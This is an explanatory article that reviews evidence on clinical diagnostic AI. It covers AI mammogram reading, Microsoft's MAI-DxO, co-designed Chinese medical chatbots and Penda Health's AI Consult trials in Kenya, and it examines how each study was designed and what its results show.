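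Another way to divide the work is for AI to replace one of the two readers. False alarms fell when AI did this in a Swedish study, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the same change with Google's software on past British mammograms and found that it would cut reading time by 32%. When the software then ran silently on new patients at 12 sites, its scores had shifted and it needed new thresholds. Such a shift matters more when AI has its own task than when it only advises, because a wrong threshold sends scans down the wrong route and there may be nobody looking at them who could notice.

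### When the AI works alone

An AI that takes cases by itself has to be good enough to work without a doctor. Evidence on this comes from MAI-DxO, which Microsoft described in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

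MAI-DxO starts from a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. One model plays five doctors. The Chinese-language *Top Journal Vindicates the "AI Doctor"* (Zimubang, 2026) describes their roles: one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely illnesses, one picks up to three tests per round, one looks for flaws in the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the reasoning for consistency. In an example from the paper, a patient had been falling over, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with past stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

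The simulation leaves out much of the work of diagnosis. The detail about fruit was in the file because a clinician had recorded it, but a real patient may not mention it or may misremember. Every published case has a diagnosis to find, so these cases give little idea of how often the system would look for an illness in someone who has none. Test results in the simulation arrive immediately. The comparison also somewhat favours the AI, because hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. The Korean-language *"Better Than Doctors"* (Park Jeong-min, 2026) attributes this objection to TechCrunch. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is preparing a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

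The result still matters, and the objection about specialists is weaker for the emergency cases. But a hospital can't use a higher average score to decide which patients to hand over to the AI. For that, it would need to know when the AI's confidence is justified, as PRAIM's designers did for mammograms.

### Loosening oversight in steps

A health service could also move from shared to separate work in steps. For example, an AI could prescribe creams to new acne patients. A physician would approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

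The pilot concerns treatment, but a sound prescription depends on correctly judging that the patient has acne. The reassurance each stage gives depends on how many cases it covers. If an AI makes a serious error at rate *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Seeing no serious errors in 100 cases is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate of up to about 3%, and seeing none in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, but stages for sepsis or cancer would need to cover far more cases.

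The reviewer also has to be able to see the mistakes. A physician who reads the AI's record of the consultation can catch a poor choice of cream, but may not notice that the patient described the rash badly. A hospital that used such a scheme would want to examine some patients from scratch at each stage.

### Who answers for a miss

Critics of separate tasks ask who is responsible when the AI clears a patient who is ill. This question largely doesn't arise in MASAI because a radiologist still read every scan. In an announcement of the results quoted by AJMC, a US journal on managed care, lead author Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload, which is a more modest claim than saying AI could replace them.

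In PRAIM's hypothetical version, where nobody reads the scans tagged "normal", the 20 women whose cancers radiologists found among those scans would have received an all-clear that no doctor had checked. They were about one in 7,700 of the women whose scans had that tag. Radiologists recalled 95 women for each of these cancers, compared with about six per cancer in the AI group as a whole. Someone looking only at totals might well accept missing the 20 cancers to avoid those recalls, but a woman among the 20 would want to know who had looked at her scan. Eisemann and colleagues say that guidelines should define when AI may replace a second reader, after an assessment of the risks and legal implications.

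Supporters can reply that two radiologists also miss cancers, as shown by the 93 interval cancers after ordinary double reading in MASAI. They can also argue that shared judgement is worse for accountability, because a radiologist can be held liable for wrongly overruling the AI or for wrongly following it. If tasks are clearly divided, the radiologist is responsible for the cases she reads, and whoever set the threshold is responsible for the rest. This is simpler, but it works only if a hospital or company accepts liability for those other cases in advance. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest certifying AI for particular clinical roles, perhaps through independent bodies, since the FDA does not regulate how a tool fits into a hospital's work.

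Evidence on what the public would accept is mixed. Only 172 of the 106,106 women eligible for MASAI declined to take part, but women were included unless they opted out, and a radiologist was going to read their scans in either group. Participants in the Geneva workshop put the right to human review at the top of their list. People could hold both attitudes, happy for AI to sort the scans as long as a person can look again. Neither finding shows how they would judge a missed cancer if software alone had cleared the scan.

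Much medical work is also hard to divide between AI and clinicians. Mammography is easier to divide because the reader answers one main question from a standard image, and a cancer registry eventually shows whether the answer was right. The Nairobi clinic visits had none of these advantages, and the officer who listened to the baby's heart needed the prompt and the stethoscope in the same few minutes. Even where work can be divided, radiologists who see only difficult scans may slowly lose their sense of what normal ones look like, a form of deskilling.

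Dividing the work also moves a decision away from the people it affects. A radiologist who sees advice on each case can adjust how much she relies on it. When a threshold routes cases, someone has already made that choice for every patient. PRAIM's thresholds came from past German screening data, and women learned at the screening site that the programme was using AI. They had no chance to say whether they preferred fewer needless recalls or a second pair of eyes, or how they felt about finding more early-stage cancers that might never spread (1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without). Rajpurkar expects frontline radiologists to adapt the three arrangements to their own needs. PRAIM's radiologists did so unprompted, by switching viewers when it suited them, but patients had no similar way to change how AI was used in their screening.

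## Do tools designed with their users perform better?

The case for designing diagnostic AI with its users rests on three claims that need different evidence: that involving users changes the tool, that staff and patients like the changed tool better and use it more, and that patients fare better, for example through fewer missed diagnoses. A project can achieve one without achieving the next. Penda changed AI Consult to suit its clinicians, but the trial found no significant fall in treatment failures.

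| Claim | A study that could show it | A study that couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement changes the tool | A log of each change and who proposed it, beside what a team without users built | A description of the workshops |
| People like the tool better and use it more | Records of use for two tools that do the same job, only one of them designed with users | A satisfaction survey about the co-designed tool |
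| Patients fare better | A randomised trial in which everyone gets a tool and only the way of designing it differs | A trial of the co-designed tool against no tool |

Most published studies are of the kinds in the right-hand column. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviews work since 2010 in which patients, carers or the public helped to shape a tool. Of the 40 studies it includes, 35 concerned ordinary software such as phone apps and telehealth services, and only two worked explicitly with AI or data-driven methods. Users took part in early design in 32 studies, but they did not help to govern or monitor a tool after launch in any of the 40, which is when a team would learn whether it had helped anyone. The studies mostly measured whether people found a tool usable, acceptable or useful, and very few measured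 trust, fairness or transparency.

### How users changed a community chatbot

On January 19, 2026, two overlapping teams in China published trials of medical chatbots that they had designed with users. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, which residents of towns and villages consult about symptoms and long-term illnesses. The chatbot asks questions, offers one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggests tests.

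The team used a role-play method in which residents and researchers acted out each other's parts. The work had four phases:

1. Contextual understanding. Twelve patients, eight carers and 16 health workers in Beijing tried three existing health chatbots alongside eight researchers. Residents played researchers and defined the problems, while researchers played patients and ran into the jargon themselves.
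2. Co-creation. Residents acted as designers of the conversation and of some short training videos. Engineers turned their requests into technical specifications.
3. Testing and refinement. Residents helped to choose what to score, such as whether a consultation lasted as long as the patient wanted. On simulated patients, the chatbot met the team's target on every measure except patients' awareness of their own health needs, which the team took as proof that the videos were necessary.
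4. Implementation and evolution. The team ran pilots with 20 patients in Beijing and 50 in ten other provinces, and repaired what went wrong.

Some of the changes are easy to trace to users' needs. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes an older woman who worried less about the AI being wrong than about not knowing how to begin, so the researchers made a video on how to start a conversation. In the Beijing pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so engineers added speech recognition. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, poor internet connections meant that only four of ten pilot users finished a consultation. Engineers shortened the chatbot's answers on slow connections and made parts of it work offline. After these changes, 98% of consultations were completed in a simulation of a very bad network.

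This is good evidence that involvement changed the tool, but some changes owed more to co-design than others. An engineer would have struggled to guess the woman's fear. The team found the connection failures in a field pilot, which any careful developer would run. These failures had not come up in the workshops, probably because the participants came from Beijing. No other team built a chatbot for the same residents without involving them, so nobody knows how many of these changes such a team would have made.

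### What the community trial compared

Li and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 11 provinces, with 2,113 people in the analysis, most of them rural. Everyone consulted the same co-designed chatbot. About half first had access to the training videos, while the others prepared only by recalling their symptoms.

A panel read the conversations without knowing who had received the videos, and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the videos and 2.34 without. When people rated their own understanding, the averages were 3.79 and 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with the videos also had longer conversations, which may have raised their scores by giving the panel more to assess.

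Both groups had the co-designed chatbot, so the trial can't show whether co-design made it better. The trial does test the videos, which residents helped to shape in the workshops. But the control group had no videos, and videos written by the researchers alone might have worked as well. Rural participants also gained less from the videos than urban participants did (0.53 points against 0.73), although the project set out to serve places with few doctors. Li and colleagues suspect that rural participants engaged less with the videos, but could not monitor who watched them.

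The trial had no usual-care group because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their routine work recorded. Instead, the researchers scored 110 recorded consultations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine platform. The chatbot with videos averaged 4.13 for diagnosis, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. The patients in these recordings were not part of the randomisation, and the doctors' small talk made their conversations easy to recognise. In 39% of the clinic recordings the doctor also examined the patient, which a chatbot can't do and a transcript hardly captures. Even if the chatbot's lead is real, an ordinary chatbot with no co-design might also have outperformed these busy doctors.

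### PreA against a report with only age and sex

The other chatbot, PreA, interviews patients just before they see a hospital specialist. Many patients in China go straight to a large hospital without a referral, so the specialist begins with almost no information. During design, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 doctors and 38 nurses tried to provoke faults in PreA. In response to their feedback, the designers limited the interview to eight to ten exchanges, and family doctors suggested which questions were most worth asking. After the interview, PreA writes a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads it on the patient's phone, which prevents doctors from copying it into the record.

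*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot, PreA, on their own, use it with help from a medical assistant, or go without it. Patients who used PreA on their own did as well as those who had help.

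| Average | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.5 minutes | None |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Consultation | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Doctor's rating of how far the report helped to coordinate care (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of how easy communication was (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

The doctor saves about 65 seconds per patient after allowing for the extra reading. The patient spends about two and a quarter minutes more in total, though perhaps during time they would otherwise have spent waiting. Doctors in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it, but this comparison was not randomised.

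Specialists whose patients had not used PreA received a report containing only the patient's age and sex. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary published in August, the physician Sanjay Basu (2026) points out that doctors will almost always prefer a full report to one with so little information. Doctors could also tell which kind of report they had, and patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, so two of the three main results depend on people who were not blinded. Tao and colleagues describe the rise in doctors' ratings as 113%, which Basu thinks inflates a gain of about two points on a five-point scale. He considers the shorter consultation time the most reliable result, because the researchers took it from electronic records. But he doubts that shortening visits is good in itself when they were already so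 short.

The trial compared PreA with almost no information rather than with a chatbot designed without users, so a paper form completed in the waiting room might have produced part of the same gain.

The study also provides little evidence about whether patients fared better. Basu notes that Tao and colleagues did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits and harms. The closest they came was training a program to tell doctors' notes written after a PreA report from notes written without one. It did little better than chance, which they take as a sign that doctors did not simply adopt PreA's suggestions. Basu replies that a record of which suggestions doctors accepted, changed or rejected would be stronger evidence. The notes also give no sign that care improved, since doctors recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in both groups.

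### Training on local consultations

Tao and colleagues base their case for co-design on an earlier experiment with simulated patients. They fine-tuned PreA on transcripts of 515 consultations recorded in rural clinics and urban health centres, training it further to imitate those conversations. The original and fine-tuned versions each interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts scored the resulting reports without knowing which version had produced them.

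The fine-tuned version did much worse. It offered no diagnosis to 30% of patients and suggested no tests to 39% when it should have. It left out questions that guidelines recommend, sometimes omitted the patient's age and sex, and picked up an unfriendly tone. The model had learned from recorded consultations that were short, averaging about one and a half to four minutes depending on the province, and it reproduced the habits of rushed doctors.

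This is a useful warning for anyone who assumes that local data will make a model fit local needs. A record shows the care that people received, while a patient in a workshop can say what was wrong with it. (Workshops can pass on local pressures too. PreA's limit of eight to ten exchanges came from people used to crowded clinics.)

Tao and colleagues go further and conclude that co-design is a more effective strategy than passively collecting local data. The experiment doesn't support this, because both versions were co-designed. Here are the scores for diagnosis, out of 5, in the four versions that a full comparison would need:

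| | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Designed with users | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Designed without users | Not tested | Not tested |

The difference between the columns is the effect of fine-tuning. The difference between the rows would be the effect of co-design, but the bottom row is empty. A tool built by a competent developer with the same OpenAI model and clinical guidelines, but no workshops, might have scored 4.6 or 3.0. Fine-tuning may also have cancelled much of the co-design in the second version, since Tao and colleagues explain that behaviour learned in fine-tuning overrides the model's written instructions when the two conflict.

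The scoring also favoured the original version, because the same panels had rated PreA during its development and the team had changed it in response to their low scores. Basu calls the simulation the least rigorous part of the work and treats its result as a hypothesis to test. He also notes that the result is evidence against fine-tuning on raw recordings, but that carefully selected recordings might do better.

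### What older decision-support trials suggest

Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, compared 162 randomised trials to find what distinguished the systems that improved care or patients' health from the rest. According to a later review of the same subject, *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, they found more success among systems that asked clinicians to give a reason for rejecting advice, and among those that advised patients as well as clinicians. Unlike some other analyses, theirs did not find an advantage for advice that appears automatically.

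These are features of the finished product, and a developer could add them without holding any workshops. However, a regression across trials can make a feature look more effective than it is. A hospital that makes its doctors justify every rejection of the tool's advice may also have managers who care more about the result, and it might have succeeded without that feature.

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, examined whether 52 features, including user involvement, predicted how often clinicians used the systems, not whether the systems were beneficial. Across 55 studies, clinicians used the systems on only 34% of the occasions when they could have. Two features predicted higher use in the final model: checking beforehand whether the patient data the system needed were available and good enough, and addressing further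 obstacles to following its recommendations, such as the cost of a medicine. Consulting local users did not predict higher use.

This is weak evidence against co-design. A one-off meeting and a year of shared decisions would both have counted as consulting users, and only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported use at all. Involving users might also work through the two features that did matter, since a nurse can tell a developer which fields in the record nobody fills in. But the finding suggests that a team gains little from consulting users unless it acts on problems like these.

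Evidence from outside clinical decision support is no more encouraging. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* found only one review with a meta-analysis of effectiveness, *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues, 2016). It covered games that promote healthy habits, and those designed with players did not improve health more than the others. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* cites two reviews of user involvement with mixed and sometimes negative results, including conflicts between users and developers and expectations that the product could not meet.

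### Two alerts for the same job

The study closest to a direct test concerns a treatment reminder that uses no AI. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics in Colorado to one of two alerts reminding clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker, a drug that prolongs life in some patients with heart failure. The team had designed one alert with clinicians and patients and tested it on clinicians. The other followed the record system supplier's specifications, with some corrections.

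| | Designed with users | Supplied by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 106 | 59 |
| Clinician engaged with the alert | 62% | 29% |
| Clinician prescribed the drug | 14% (15 alerts) | 0% |

The researchers stopped the trial early because the vendor's alert had not changed any prescriptions, and the health system kept the co-designed alert. This supports the claim that clinicians use a tool more when users have helped to design it. The trial measured prescribing, which is closer to patient outcomes than a satisfaction score is.

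The two alerts differed in so many ways, though, that the trial can't show which difference mattered. Only the vendor's alert had a "dismiss" button. The easiest way to close the co-designed alert was to press "accept", which prepared an order for the drug. This probably raised the 62%, since the researchers counted clinicians as engaged if they did anything except dismiss the alert outright. Two clinicians ordered the drug by accident, and the pharmacy processed both prescriptions, but the patients didn't collect them. The researchers left those orders out of the 14%.

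The vendor's alert also contained clinical mistakes. It skipped patients with an allergy to some asthma inhalers, which are a different kind of drug from beta-blockers. A pharmacist checking the specifications could have caught that without involving users. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that 80% of the decisions in designing such an alert need no local input, since any doctor considering a beta-blocker wants to see the patient's blood pressure and heart rate. On that estimate, much of the benefit came from good general design, which a vendor could provide to every hospital.

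The trial was small, and the analysis treated alerts as independent although many came from the same clinics, so the differences are less certain than they look. The trial also did not measure whether patients lived longer or felt better.

### A trial that would settle the question

*Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research*, a review that faced the same gap in another field, calls for controlled trials that vary the level of participation, including none. For a diagnostic chatbot, such a trial could run as follows:

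1. Several teams receive the same model, task, budget, deadline and medical advisers. A lottery decides which teams share their decisions with clinicians, patients and carers.
2. The remaining teams spend the same money on standard methods, such as clinical guidelines, usability tests and field pilots.
3. Every team logs each change and the reason for it, then freezes its chatbot.
4. The researchers randomly assign clinics to the finished chatbots and leave some clinics without one.
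5. They record how often people use each chatbot and what clinicians do with its advice. Later, a panel that doesn't know which version a patient used decides whether the diagnosis was right.

Researchers could use the logs to identify changes that only the teams with users made. Patients and doctors would not know how their version was designed, which would remove most of the problem with unblinded ratings that Basu found in the PreA trial.

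The trial needs several teams because a comparison of one co-designed chatbot with one other tests two products. The co-designed one might win because its engineers were better. Suppose chatbots made in the same way differ from each other by a standard deviation of *T* because some teams are more skilled, and clinics using the same chatbot differ by *C*. With *k* teams for each method and *m* clinics for each team, the uncertainty (standard error) in the effect of co-design is

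√[2 × (*T*² ÷ *k* + *C*² ÷ (*k* × *m*))]

Adding clinics shrinks only the second term. With invented values of 5 percentage points for *T* and 10 for *C*, the uncertainty is:

| Teams per method | Clinics per team | Clinics per method | Uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 3.9 |

Six teams with five clinics each give a much better answer than one team with a hundred.

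The trial must also be large enough to detect a difference in patients' health. If chatbots made without users led to a missed diagnosis in 5% of patients and co-designed ones in 4%, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed for each method:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate (0.045) and *d* is the difference (0.01), so *n* is about 6,900, before allowing for differences between teams and clinics. The two Chinese trials, with about 2,100 patients each, were large enough to detect changes in ratings and consultation times, but probably not a change of this size in missed diagnoses.

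Hospitals could answer the narrower question of use much sooner. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how to run quick randomised comparisons of alert designs inside the patient record system. A hospital could use this method to compare a screen its nurses designed with the vendor's standard one.

The full trial is most practical for chatbots like PreA, which its developers shaped mainly by writing instructions for an existing model. Twelve teams could each produce a version at modest cost compared with the trial. Twelve AI mammogram readers would cost far more, because each team would have to train its own model for users to have any say in the data.

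## Does workflow fit change what clinicians do and how patients fare?

If workflow fit matters, clinicians should use a tool more and follow its advice more often when it fits the way they work, and their patients should then do better. Penda Health, the chain of Nairobi clinics, is a useful case for checking both effects because it has run its LLM adviser, AI Consult, in two forms. In 2024 clinicians had to press a button to open it, and from January 2025 it ran automatically in the background of the patient record.

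### Why clinicians left the button alone

In 2019 and 2020, before AI Consult, Penda built a simpler kind of decision support into its records, with rule-based reminders for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, alongside other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients a clinical officer sees in a day, so Penda added an LLM in February 2024.

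Clinicians who wanted the AI tool's advice clicked a button, chose a type of reply, and read it before returning to the patient. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, list four types: a full consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan and, from September, comments on the clinician's notes. Clinicians chose the summary in 61% of uses and comments on their notes in 0.3%, although the quality of every other reply depended on those notes.

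Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits, but that figure probably comes from a late period or a favourable sample. In the system's logs from February to October 2024, clinicians opened the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits. The share rose from 4% to 47% over the eight months. Use also varied by clinic, reaching 81% at Kangemi in September but only 41% at Umoja 2.

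Poor advice does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Penda's quality team scored 100 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and gave 85 of them a 4 or a 5 and none a 1 or a 2. In a larger review, reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians read 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged 7.8% of the replies potentially harmful, but 99% matched local guidelines. In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing after reading a reply.

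The changes clinicians did make had mixed results. The advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes in full or in part. The physicians reviewed only the longest type of reply, which busy clinicians had mostly stopped choosing, so the shorter summaries may have done better.

Obong’o and colleagues mapped visits step by step and interviewed staff to find out why clinicians skipped the tool. A visit could involve five decisions about it, starting with whether to open it. Clinicians mostly opened it for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. That saves time, but a clinician who has misjudged a familiar-looking case sees no reason to ask for help. Obong’o and colleagues call this underuse due to overconfidence, and recommend that developers look for alternatives to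 tools that run only on request. Vyonne Njeri, who found the baby's heart defect after a yellow prompt, told NPR that on any other day the baby "would have just gone home". If the tool had only offered a button, she probably would not have pressed it for what looked like a cold.

### Redesigning the tool around the visit

With the new version, clinicians no longer had to decide whether to ask the tool for advice. Korom and colleagues describe its development as co-design with frontline clinicians, but they report that Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification and that the frontline clinicians mostly tested the tool and commented on it. On Delgado and colleagues' scale, that is closer to consultation than to shared control.

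The model runs each time a clinician leaves one of the main fields in the record, because advice at the next handover had come too late. The software sends the model the current record, and the model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

The three colours also came out of testing. The first design had only the red pop-up for serious problems. Many useful corrections were of moderate importance and did not justify a pop-up, so Penda added the yellow bell. The first design also showed nothing when the model found no problems, and clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way, so Penda added the green tick to let them carry on.

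Penda set the thresholds between colours by writing instructions for the model, with example cases of each colour. It made missing vital signs a red alert, because no one can safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them, but made the requirements for patient history less strict. Penda made more adjustments in response to clinicians' comments during the first month. The model's output had called for details that Penda does not routinely collect and tests that its clinics do not have.

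Penda's staff did not discover that the tool was too slow until they watched clinicians at work in every clinic. It had been quick in testing, but when many clinicians used it at the same time, its replies arrived too late to help them make decisions. Engineers rebuilt the software until a reply took less than three seconds on average.

Clinicians had to adapt too. Some were used to writing their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit and to wait for the advice before sending the patient on, which Korom and colleagues call a major workflow change for some. If the tool had been fitted to these clinicians' existing habits, its advice would have come too late to use.

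### The "left in red" rate

On January 30, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. This let Penda fairly compare the two groups on the measure it cared about most, the share of visits "left in red".

Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a viral cold and a red alert appears. She has to acknowledge the alert but can still keep the prescription. If she removes the prescription, the model checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. If she keeps it, the visit counts as left in red because the last check was red.

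In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as clinicians who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were not acting on them. From March it set out to change that:

- A respected colleague in each clinic explained how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback.
- Training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.
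- Each clinician received her own left-in-red rate and saw which tenth of her colleagues she fell into. Many were surprised by their position.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid alerts. The first check came back red in 35% of their visits, down from 45%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. The coaching did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left most visits in red slipped back towards the end.

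Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but the timing makes it hard to say how much. Penda had repaired the delay shortly before the coaching started, and early in the rollout the red alerts did not always appear on the screen, so part of the improvement may have come from clinicians starting to see them. Either way, the background tool had little effect until people worked on how it was used, much as Sepsis Watch at Duke depended on nurses' phone calls.

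The rate of visits left in red has weaknesses as a target, because a clinician may have missed the alert, ignored it, or read it and rightly disagreed. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Ranking clinicians on this rate gives them a reason to clear alerts whether or not the alerts are right, and sometimes they can do so just by typing more.

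Korom and colleagues had physicians rate the notes from a sample of visits, without knowing the model's output, to test the colours against independent opinion. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, by the colour of the last check.

| Part of the visit | Left red | Left yellow | Left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
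| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, visits left in red were much more likely to contain an error, so reducing the share of visits left in red was a sensible aim. For the choice of tests, the colour did not help predict errors. A green tick on a diagnosis was wrong about one time in five, which matters if clinicians take it to mean the diagnosis is correct.

### Fewer errors in the notes

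The 2025 study covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored history taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results come from the seven weeks after the coaching began.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each error avoided |
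|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The two columns together imply the underlying error rates. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits lowers the rate by about 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. By the same calculation, treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%. These gains are worthwhile, but by the panel's standard nearly half the patients still had an error in their treatment.

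In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that coaching made the difference, although the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap.

OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians on the panel. Random assignment and blind rating protect against much of the bias this could cause. They do less about the difficulty of judging whether a visit contained an error, and when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on this was only fair.

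A larger problem is that the panel saw only the notes, not the patients. The biggest improvement was in history taking, where the notes depend most on how much a clinician writes down. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who asked about allergies but did not record the answer would have been counted as making an error, and the tool would have prompted her to write it down. Part of the 32% may therefore be better recording of the same care. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

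When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Counting how many sought care elsewhere would have been an unreliable substitute. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go to another clinic or pharmacy (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this is because many patients wanted medicine, whether or not they needed it. A tool that reduced needless prescribing could therefore look worse on this measure.

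Of the patients whose care staff reported as a safety concern, two died, one in each group. The model had raised red alerts about both. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was not shown the alerts because the tool was running silently. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The alerts advised giving oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably in that early period, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. Two deaths are too few to prove anything about the tool, but they show that a correct alert can help only if the clinician sees it.

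### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, it enrolled patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

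Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which reports counted as treatment failure. Follow-up was far better than in the earlier study, with 90 of the 9,691 patients lost.

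Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). But the interval ranges from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness.

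Results for what clinicians did were less encouraging. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults when they had the tool and 5.5% when they did not. Testing before malaria treatment and referral of malnourished children did not differ reliably either. Some of these groups were small, so a modest effect could have been missed. The screen also let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel that rated the notes as better may sometimes have been grading the model's writing.

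The clearest practical gain was in cost. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and the model cost about 4 cents. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and it leaves out the cost of the software, support and staff time around the model. Unlike in the 2025 study, visit length barely differed in the trial, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

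Treatment failed for more patients with AI Consult than without it, but the adjusted result leans in the tool's favour. NPR reported only the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in failures. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their patient counts for each clinic suggest a reason.

The trial assigned clinicians to groups, and the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. At Pipeline, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Kawangware, 24 saw a clinician without it and 329 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, perhaps because their patients are poorer or sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

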